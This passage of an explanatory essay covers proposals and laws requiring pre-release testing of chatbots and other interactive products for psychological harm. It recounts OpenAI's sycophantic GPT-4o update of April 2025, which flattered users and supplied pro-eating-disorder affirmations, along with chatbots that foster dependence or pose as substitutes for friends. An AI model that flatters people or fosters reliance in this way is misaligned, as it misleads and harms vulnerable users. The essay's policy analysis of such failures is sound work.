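# Testing interactive consumer systems for psychological harm before release: the proposed duty and its precedents

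## The proposal, and how interactive systems are released today

An interactive consumer system is a digital product that responds to what each user does, such as a chatbot, a recommender feed on a social platform, a game or a talking toy. Developers usually release these products without first proving to any authority that they are psychologically safe. Over the past decade, some lawyers, computer scientists, psychiatrists and campaigners have called for some form of proof. The fullest version of their proposal would bar developers from releasing an interactive consumer system, or a major change to one, until tests on a large enough group of people have shown that it does not cause psychological harm beyond a set limit. As of December 2026, this is only a proposal. The closest digital laws require a written risk assessment, and none is known to require a trial on a large population.

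A legislator writing this duty into law would have to define five things. The first is harm, which could mean a suicide attempt, a worse score on a depression questionnaire, or dependence on the product itself. The second is the test, which could be anything from scripted conversations graded by software to an experiment on thousands of volunteers. The third is how many people must take part, and whether they include those most at risk, such as children or people with a history of psychosis. The fourth is a pass mark, which is needed because some users of any very popular product will fall ill whatever the product does. The fifth is who decides whether the product passes, which could be the developer, an outside auditor, or a regulator with the power to refuse release. People who use much the same slogan have given very different answers, and several of them have never asked for a trial on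 people.

### Who has asked for it

An early version of the proposal came from administrative law. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a new federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Makers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to show that their products were safe and effective for their intended use before putting them on the market, and the agency would work out with each applicant which studies could prove it. Tutt argued that buyers cannot judge an opaque system for themselves, that lawsuits and bad publicity correct mistakes too slowly when nobody can trace a harm to its source, and that some failures would be grave. Tutt also sketched pass marks, such as requiring proof, with 95% statistical confidence, that a self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100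 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012.

The article's worked examples cover driving, share trading and the screening of job applicants, and none concerns psychological harm. The article sets aside programs that predict which films people will want to watch as "not necessarily dangerous if they fail". That exemption now looks like a weakness, because much of the complaint against recommender feeds and companion chatbots (those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations) is about what happens when they succeed in holding someone's attention.

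Two later articles used drug trials, as well as the FDA, as a model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, called for such trials in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (WIRED, 2019). In *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz called for randomised controlled trials of new algorithms. These trials assign people by chance to use a product or to a comparison, such as an older version or no product. With large enough groups, chance spreads other differences between people roughly evenly, so researchers can attribute a gap in outcomes to the product. Véliz wanted these trials because, she argued, predictive programs confuse correlation with causation and can create self-fulfilling prophecies, which is a separate concern from a user's state of mind.

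In his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Russell put the burden of proof on the provider, who must show that a system meets set safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. If the provider cannot show that, he writes, "so be it". He does treat minds as at risk, arguing from theory and simulation that feeds trained to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable. He complains that outsiders cannot run the large experiments that would test this, because the companies keep their platforms closed. But he offers no criterion for psychological harm, and the behaviours he lists as grounds for taking a system off the market are things like self-replication, breaking into other computers and defaming real people.

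The complaint about closed platforms may be the better argument for a duty. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) repeats the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines do less, on this view, because a rich company can budget for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) likewise highlights the FDA's "approval gates", each of which requires the developer to prove its case. Both reports are about AI in general, but the argument also applies to chatbots. Even someone who doubts that chatbots often harm people can accept it, because the developer has the users and the data but currently has little reason to look for evidence of harm.

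Clinicians have asked for something looser. *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) printed an open letter with about 1,200 signatures, whose thirteen demands include "independent safety testing before launch". The letter does not define the test. In *Written Testimony* to an Oregon Senate committee, McLean (2026) worded the demand as testing "prior to deployment at scale". Since McLean co-wrote the letter, this may be only a change of wording, but a statute that used the second version would let a developer serve a small public before testing. McLean also argues that the deeper danger lies in companions that work as designed, always available and always reassuring. Testing only for malfunctions would not detect that danger.

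In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2026) calls for stress tests on every new model before public release, and on existing models too. He favours a method devised by a software researcher, Monperrus, and an engineer, Stenqvist. A language model plays a patient with psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder, and the chatbot's behaviour over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges is rated using a scoring guide based on clinical criteria. This puts no real patients at risk. As of February 2026, the method's inventors had not yet checked with practitioners whether the simulated patients were realistic, and Frances thought it was far too early to know if the approach was feasible.

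The journalist Jacob Ward has drafted a California statute, the *Independent Validation of AI Mental-Health Safety Measures Act*. Developers of large general-purpose models would give academic or civil-society researchers secure access to data, including logs, to check whether the developers' mental-health safeguards work. Companies that comply would gain some protection from liability and could bid for public contracts. Those that refuse would face fines, and repeat offenders would face temporary limits on deployment in California. The draft sets no condition on release and does not call for trials on people.

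*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief on companion chatbots, makes the most developed case for approval before launch. Bernstein sorts the harms into three layers: missing guardrails, as when a chatbot encourages suicide; design that fosters dependence; and the loss of social skills, especially in children. Before launch, a company would have to provide evidence on each layer, showing that its product stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

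US regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend a medical use, so most companion chatbots are not regulated as medical devices. Bernstein proposes that the law consider a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intention. Bernstein also argues that a firm that makes its companion less absorbing loses users to rivals that do not, so no firm wants to go first, and only a rule that binds them all removes this disadvantage. The brief leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency should enforce the rule.

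It also does not explain how to produce the evidence, which would be much harder for some of the three items than for others. Scripted conversations could test guardrails in days. Testing for excessive use would require a definition of "excessive" and weeks of usage records. To show that a companion does not displace relationships, a developer would need to compare users with similar people who went without it, probably over a long period. Bernstein concedes that the full consequences may not be visible for years. The brief uses drug trials as its model throughout but specifies no trial design, sample size or threshold. It puts more immediate emphasis on the power to recall companions already in use.

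Trials are the central demand only in the 2019 and 2021 articles. Tutt and Bernstein model their proposals on the institution that requires such trials for medicines, but leave the choice of studies for later. Frances, Ward and the clinicians, in their letter, call for independent testing or validation, a requirement that testing with a panel of simulated patients might meet.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

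Developers already test their systems before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new versions of ChatGPT that spring. It began with automated evaluations, running the model on prepared sets of prompts and scoring the answers for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In-house experts then spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations followed, some of which could block a launch. Those dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The most capable models got further tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons.

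The company then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or new version of the product, usually without their specific consent. The method is that of a randomised trial, but the test measures whether people like the product. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A trial for psychological harm would measure something like loneliness or depression, would ask participants for consent first, and would have to run long enough for changes in those measures to appear.

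OpenAI has taken part in a trial of that kind. According to McLean, the company and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised experiment on close to 1,000 adults, with approval from an ethics board, and published it in 2025. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. However, participants largely chose how long they talked, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

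The last step is a staged release, in which the developer opens the product to a growing share of users to catch faults before they reach many people. The protection this gives depends on how long each stage lasts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after its usual checks, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Bloomberg reported a case, repeated in the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations praising hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

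OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward. The company believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns,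 and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was almost bound to favour the new model, because training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up and the test then counted thumbs-up. A larger sample would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

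Releasing the new version in stages did little good, because the rollout was complete before monitoring caught the fault. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

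Advocates of a pre-release duty can fairly cite this as evidence that a developer's own checks, run in good faith, can miss a psychological risk. It is weaker evidence for a trial on a large population, because a simple test for flattery, or more trust in the testers, would probably have stopped the release. The account also doesn't establish how much harm the update did, since it describes the model's replies but gives no data on how they affected the people who read them.

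The episode also bears on what should trigger a duty to test. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. A rule limited to new products would not have covered it. But the company had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so covering them all would have required a trial roughly every ten weeks. Even a four-week study would have taken up much of each interval.

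### What OpenAI has added since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an opt-in trial phase. The mental-health tests took longer, and after OpenAI launched its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* still listed emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy as work in progress.

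In October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.1 confirms that its pre-release review now includes both new categories.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model reads each reply and checks that it contains nothing the company's policies disallow. The test conversations are deliberately hard, partly because such conversations are rare in real use. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, automated grading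 found the October version of GPT-5 compliant 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and judged that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. For emotional reliance the drop was 42%, whereas the automated failure rate fell from 50% to 3%. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two evaluations used different older models for comparison, but a regulator would have to specify which kind of grading counts. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a pass mark that depended on a few percentage points would mean little.

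OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) extends the approach from emergencies to ordinary conversations about stress and relationships. More than 80 licensed experts helped build this set of tests, which is open, so outsiders can run it too. Like the earlier tests, it evaluates replies and does not follow users for a month to see whether they sleep worse or stop calling their friends. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI. If the 2025 estimate for psychosis and mania still held, about 700,000 of them would show possible signs each week.

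In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its testers found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that guardrails the product was supposed to include did not work as promised. The clinicians' letter demands similar independent safety testing, but before launch.

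## What would count as psychological harm

Common Sense Media's testers and OpenAI's graders both judged what a chatbot wrote. A duty to prevent psychological harm also needs to define which effects on users count as harm, and "psychological harm" can mean at least five different things.

The narrowest kind of psychological harm is a diagnosable disorder or a suicidal act, such as psychosis or an attempted suicide. Hardly anyone would dispute that these are harms, but they are rare, and a diagnosis requires a clinician. It is far more common for someone's symptoms to worsen without reaching the threshold for a disorder, for instance when a user sleeps badly and feels low for a month. Dependence, or compulsive use, is mainly a loss of control. The user means to stop at midnight but carries on until three and does badly at school, perhaps without feeling sad. People can also lose human relationships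 or skills. A teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may drift away from friends or never learn how to make up with them, and it could be years before anyone notices. Finally, a product can distort what people believe or choose, as when a chatbot convinces a user that he has overturned modern physics, which may make him feel wonderful.

A definition built on distress would therefore miss some of the people whose families are most worried about them, but a definition wide enough to include everyone would cover too much. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, defines "emotional and relational harms" as negative outcomes of interactions with chatbots that affect people's psychological states, emotional conditions and social lives. That definition works for a report, but as a legal standard it would cover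 even minor disappointments. JCOTS also found little evidence so far that particular design features cause such harms across a whole population, although evidence of a correlation is growing. A statute that required proof of causation at that level would cover very little today.

### The wording of five laws

California's SB 1119, a law on children's use of companion chatbots signed on 10 September 2026, will require operators to assess the risk of each "covered harm" before release. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines the psychological part of that term as "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child".

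Nearly every word of the definition narrows it. "Severe" leaves out most worsening of symptoms, though the statute sets no clinical threshold. "Reasonably foreseeable" excludes harm the developer could not have anticipated, but that becomes harder to argue with each published case. "Reasonable child" adapts the "reasonable person" of negligence law. The definition covers only children, meaning anyone under 18, so one standard has to fit both a six-year-old and a student about to leave school. The phrase also seems to exclude harm that only an unusually fragile child would suffer, although a court might read it as a reasonable child in the same circumstances. On the stricter reading, the definition might not cover harm from a chatbot that is safe for most teenagers but dangerous for those prone to psychosis.

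However, "psychological or emotional" requires no diagnosis, and the legislature loosened the causal link while considering the bill. The June version required the harm to be "proximately caused" by use of the chatbot, a legal term for a sufficiently close connection, according to the analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text replaces this with "caused".

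The definition does not mention dependence, lost relationships or distorted beliefs. SB 1119 instead addresses them through a list of chatbot behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, whether or not anyone is harmed. These include encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and flattery out of proportion to the context. The June version of the bill defined excessive sycophancy by its likely effect, a substantial impairment of the user's autonomy or choice. The final version is easier to grade from a transcript, but it is less closely tied to harm.

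The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) on general product safety starts from a much broader idea of health. One of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties) repeats the World Health Organization's definition of health as a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being. By that standard, hardly anyone is healthy and almost any product could be harmful. Another recital calls for safety assessments to consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. But the articles that define and require safety do not mention mental health. They allow a product to carry the minimum risks compatible with its use, if these are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. The regulation also excludes services, so it may cover a connected gadget but not a chatbot that people reach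 through a website.

The EU considered stronger wording for toys but dropped it. The European Commission's 2023 proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, would have barred toys that put at risk "the psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development of children". The trade association Toy Industries of Europe objected in its *Proposal for a new Toy Safety Regulation* (2023), arguing that assessments of these risks would always be too subjective, that no standards existed for making them, and that authorities in 27 countries would disagree. It also warned that the wording could cast doubt on toy swords and rainbow-coloured teddy bears.

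The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), requires that toys not endanger "safety or health". The hazards that every safety assessment must cover range from chemicals to radioactivity, but none are psychological. Mental health appears only in a recital about digitally connected toys, with the qualifier "where appropriate". A regulator could still argue that "health" includes mental health, but the maker of a talking toy could reply that legislators considered the words "mental health" and took them out. The new rules will apply to toys placed on the market from August 2030, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas.

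Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under a recital, significant harm includes sufficiently important effects on psychological health. The ban would probably not cover an AI companion that never lies but gradually takes the place of a user's friends. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which do not obviously include heartbreak or ordinary loneliness.

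The narrowest wording is in the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, people can claim compensation for personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". *Directive (EU) 2024 of the European Parliament and the Council on liability*, a software testers' forum post written before the directive was published, quotes a recital that adds that the damage must affect the victim's general state of health and could require therapy. The directive protects adults as well as children, and doctors and courts already know how to apply this kind of test. But it leaves out loneliness, lost friendships and false beliefs short of delusion. It would also leave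 out most dependence, unless a doctor could diagnose it.

### Hard cases

A film that makes people cry intentionally causes emotional pain. None of these laws was written to stop such films, and most exclude them with a qualifier, such as "severe" in California or "medically recognised" in the liability directive. But none specifies that the harm must be lasting. Audiences know roughly what to expect, and they are usually fine by the next morning. A definition that required some impairment to persist after use would exclude these films, and most of the toy industry's examples, without anyone having to judge whether a product is in good taste.

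Whether a lonely user who finds comfort in a chatbot and then sees friends less often is worse off depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. The friends may have been unkind, and the comfort may have helped the user through a bad winter. The benefits can be large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adult users of a companion app credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These were self-reports with no comparison group, but a rule that counted only lost time with friends would leave out such benefits entirely. The lonely user's case would involve no damage under the liability directive. It might involve no covered harm under SB 1119 either, though the chatbot might still breach the bill if it had encouraged a child's reliance. None of the five definitions settles whether gains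 in one outcome can offset losses in another, so legislators have to decide.

Grief over an update is harder still to classify. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play from it. Days earlier, Italy's data-protection authority had acted against the app, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users felt that their companion had turned cold or become someone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later studied the reaction and found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it. Their distress was real but might not lead to a diagnosis. Under the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), prolonged grief disorder applies only after the death of someone close, so a grieving Replika user would need another diagnosis, such as depression, to meet the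 directive's test.

The case also shows how a pre-release duty could backfire. If every major change must avoid causing distress, an update that makes a companion less seductive could fail, because the people most attached to the old version will suffer most from the new one. A developer would then have a legal reason to keep the riskier product running. One way to avoid this is to count the pain of withdrawal against the version that created the attachment. That seems to me to place the blame correctly, but it doesn't help the person who is grieving, and the developer would still have a duty to manage the change gently.

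The last case is the user who prefers the version that harms them. The GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test, and the Assembly committee's analysis cites experiments in which people trusted flattering chatbots more even as the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A legislator who treats preference as proof of benefit would approve such products, but one who ignores preference could end up banning ordinary pleasures. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, takes a middle course with a design code that sets protective defaults but lets an informed adult override them, for example by asking for role-play. This works when people know what they are choosing, but it works badly for flattery, because few people would ask for it by name and it is most effective on those who mistake it for an honest opinion.

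### From harm to endpoint

To test for these harms, researchers must define each one as an endpoint, the outcome a study is designed to measure. They can use measures from medicine for symptoms and suicidality, but the tools for measuring dependence and lost relationships are weaker.

| Scale | What it measures | Scoring | What change matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | 0 to 27; clinicians often treat 10 as the point for a closer look | About 5 points for one person, by a common rule of thumb |
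| UCLA Loneliness Scale (version 3) | The feeling of lacking company or closeness, in 20 questions | 20 to 80 | No agreed figure |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) | Suicidal thoughts, in five levels up to a plan with intent, and suicidal behaviour | Separate ratings for thoughts and behaviour | Any new attempt, or a move to thoughts with intent |
| Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale | Six signs of compulsive use over the past year | 6 to 30; researchers have proposed different cut-offs | No agreed figure |

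The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers the previous two weeks, so crying at a film one evening would barely affect the score. It is a screening tool and cannot replace a diagnosis. One question covers thoughts of death or self-harm, but it does not separate a passing wish to be dead from a plan. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) does, which is why drug trials already use it to monitor suicidality. However, the most serious answers are rare, and a trial of ordinary size may record none.

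A clinically important change is one large enough to matter to a patient, whereas a statistically significant change can be trivial if the study is big enough. The 5-point rule for the PHQ-9 applies to individuals and is misleading when applied to averages. If a chatbot raises the average score by half a point, every user may have become very slightly sadder, or one in ten may have worsened by 5 points while the rest stayed the same. Only in the second case is anyone seriously harmed. A rule meant to protect the minority should therefore compare the share of users who deteriorate by 5 points or more with the share in a group without the product.

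The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures a feeling, so a companion system that soothes its user could improve the score while the user's friendships lapse. Researchers also need to measure actual contact, for example with the Lubben Social Network Scale, on which people report how many relatives and friends they see, hear from and can call on. The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial measured both loneliness and social contact.

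Self-report is a weak measure of distorted beliefs, because people who hold a false belief think it is true. Psychiatric researchers partly address this with the Peters Delusions Inventory, which lists unusual beliefs and has people rate how distressing, absorbing and convincing they find each one. The inventory was designed for delusion-like thinking, and would not identify a user whom a chatbot has wrongly persuaded to leave a spouse.

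Grading a chatbot's replies is easier than following its users. Huang and colleagues checked 26 models and found that, where a conversation invited it, the models offered themselves as a substitute for human relationships in 63% of checks. In medical terms, this rate is a surrogate endpoint, like blood pressure in a trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes. Doctors trust blood pressure because decades of studies tie it to strokes. Nobody has yet shown how many friendships a given rate of such replies causes users to lose, so a lower rate is encouraging but cannot establish that users are better off.

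Time spent is a poor surrogate for psychological harm, though a tempting one because every developer already logs it. Two hours of Spanish practice count the same as two hours spent elaborating a delusion, and a single bad reply to a suicidal user takes seconds. Heavy use may also be a result of loneliness, a possibility that the OpenAI and MIT trial left open. A developer could also reduce the hours by making the product slower, without helping anyone. SB 1119 uses time to set default limits for children of one hour a session and two hours a day, which is reasonable as a precaution that parents can adjust. Logs become more informative about harm when researchers combine them with other evidence, such as use in the middle of the night by people who say they have tried to cut down.

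### The dispute over "addiction"

Many people who call a product addictive mean that its users try to cut down and fail. Supporters of the word point out that doctors no longer reserve it for drugs. ICD-11 lists gambling disorder and gaming disorder among disorders due to addictive behaviours. To diagnose gaming disorder, a clinician looks for impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to it over other activities, and continued play despite harm, with significant impairment in daily life. A chatbot user could plausibly fit that description.

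In an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid smartphone users to reduce their social media use for a time. Participants continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that past use had been increasing later use. They also used it less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This method partly addresses the case of the user who prefers the harmful version, because it compares what people do in the moment with what they would choose for themselves in advance.

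Critics reply that a habit people regret falls far short of a disorder, and that the questionnaires would classify people as addicted to almost anything. In a 2021 satire, Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded well-known social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends, then gave them to 807 people. By the usual scoring methods, 69% were addicted to their friends. Critics also worry that the addiction label distracts from the cause of the use. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night because of depression needs treatment for depression, and taking away the chatbot might make things worse.

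The satire is a stronger objection to the questionnaires than to the idea of addiction. It shows that preoccupation and a wish for more are poor evidence of illness when the activity is social, but it doesn't apply to people who lose jobs or sleep and cannot stop. Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, has a separate diagnosis for social media or chatbot addiction. California's legislators avoided the argument by using the word "reliance" in SB 1119, and many researchers prefer the term "problematic use".

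A pre-release test could likewise measure loss of control and its consequences directly. It could hardly rely on a diagnosis of gaming disorder, because clinicians normally look for signs over at least 12 months, and a four-week trial would be too short to produce a diagnosis even if the product were causing the disorder. The diagnostic label matters much more in a claim under the EU's liability directive, because a user who cannot stop counts as having suffered damage only if the condition is medically recognised.

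## Digital laws that already require an assessment before release

California, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have already enacted part of the proposed duty by requiring some companies to assess risks before they launch or change a product. Utah rewards makers of therapy chatbots that test them before release. All five jurisdictions mostly let the company choose its evidence. They differ more on which products they cover and which events require a new assessment. Both questions are hard to settle for chatbots, because the same assistant can help with a tax return and console someone after a divorce, and its developer may retrain it several times a year.

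### California: an assessment the state rarely sees

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to complete a risk assessment before offering a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot to users in the state. Operators that exclude minors must instead determine users' ages and publish an account of how they do so. Supporters call SB 1119 Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

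The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, and these harms include severe psychological harm to a reasonable child. The operator must also outline its method, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any other tests it used. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This encourages operators to run their own tests, but the statute sets no minimum, so an operator could run a public benchmark and add a paragraph explaining why that was enough. The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk it has found. The text printed by GovBuddy contains no score that a chatbot must reach, so a company may release a product with some known risk remaining.

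Nobody outside the company automatically receives the assessment. The public gets a child safety policy that outlines the protections. Chatbots already on the market must have their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, and then one every two years. The auditors report on whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and they describe the testing behind its safeguards, but the statute doesn't require them to decide whether the chatbot is safe. The state's Attorney General receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report only for cause.

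An operator must have an audit before a substantial modification only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a reason to find no increase, since finding one would require an audit and delay the release. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. While the bill was before the legislature, American Innovators Network, a trade group, objected that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The exemption partly addresses that objection.

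Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. It is unclear which children a missing assessment "affects". If a court counted every child who used the unassessed version, an operator with 100,000 such users could owe up to $500 million for a negligent violation or $1.5 billion for an intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm, but only if it results from a breach of certain safeguards, such as the crisis protocol or the time limits. They cannot sue because the operator skipped its risk assessment or did it badly.

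California's SB 1119 requires one test on people. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to make sure both groups can find and use the safety features. Legislators were therefore willing to require a test on children, but it covers only the safety controls, not the chatbot's effect on the children.

### China: a filing at launch and another at scale

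Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must carry out a safety assessment and file a report with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

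China's rules on AI companion and emotional interaction services require providers to carry out an assessment when they launch such a service or add such a feature to an existing one, and again when new technology brings about a major change. Providers must also do an assessment when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when there are risks to national security or the public interest. The regulator can demand one at other times. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, interprets the launch rule as requiring an assessment beforehand. The wording of City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), is closer to "when" the provider launches.

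In practice, app stores may determine when the assessment gets done. They must check whether an app has completed its assessment and filings, and act against apps that break the rules, which can mean refusing to list them. Private companies therefore help enforce the duty before an app's release, but services that people reach through a website do not have to go through this check.

The report must cover the provider's safety measures and training data, how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress, and how it protects children and older people. It must also cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, as well as how the provider handles complaints and fixes known problems. Much of this information exists only once people are using the product. For example, a company can do little more than guess at hours of use on launch day, but it can report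 them accurately at 100,000 monthly users. The second filing, made when this evidence is available, is therefore a sensible idea for any pre-release duty.

The list surprisingly omits emotional dependence. The measures forbid providers from flattering users into dependence or making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, but the closest item in the assessment is time spent, which is a poor proxy for harm. A catch-all item for "other" matters would let a provider report on dependence, or let a regulator ask it to.

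Provincial offices review the reports on paper once a year. They can inspect a company on site and order it to redo a missing assessment, but the measures don't require a company to wait for their decision before launching. Fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A provider can also be ordered to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat.

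The measures encourage but don't require providers to test products in a sandbox, a controlled environment that the state is helping to build. Supporting technical standards still need work, according to a standards official quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) want China to add a mechanism for testing risk in advance. If they are right, even the strictest filing rule among these laws still lacks adequate advance testing of risk. They also want China to consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

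### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they deploy any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks identified. It applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The systemic risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. One recital also mentions interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

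The company sends its report to the Commission and to a national regulator, pays for an independent audit each year, and later publishes both documents with confidential parts removed. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 34 doesn't require approval before release, but in 2024 a product came off the market within weeks of its launch, partly because its assessment was missing.

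TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. Adults could exchange points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme could be addictive, and was especially concerned about children because it doubted that TikTok was checking ages effectively.

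Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted commitments from TikTok concerning investigation into TikTok Lite Rewards* records that on 17 April the Commission sent TikTok a request for information, giving it 24 hours to provide the risk assessment it should have completed before launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later.

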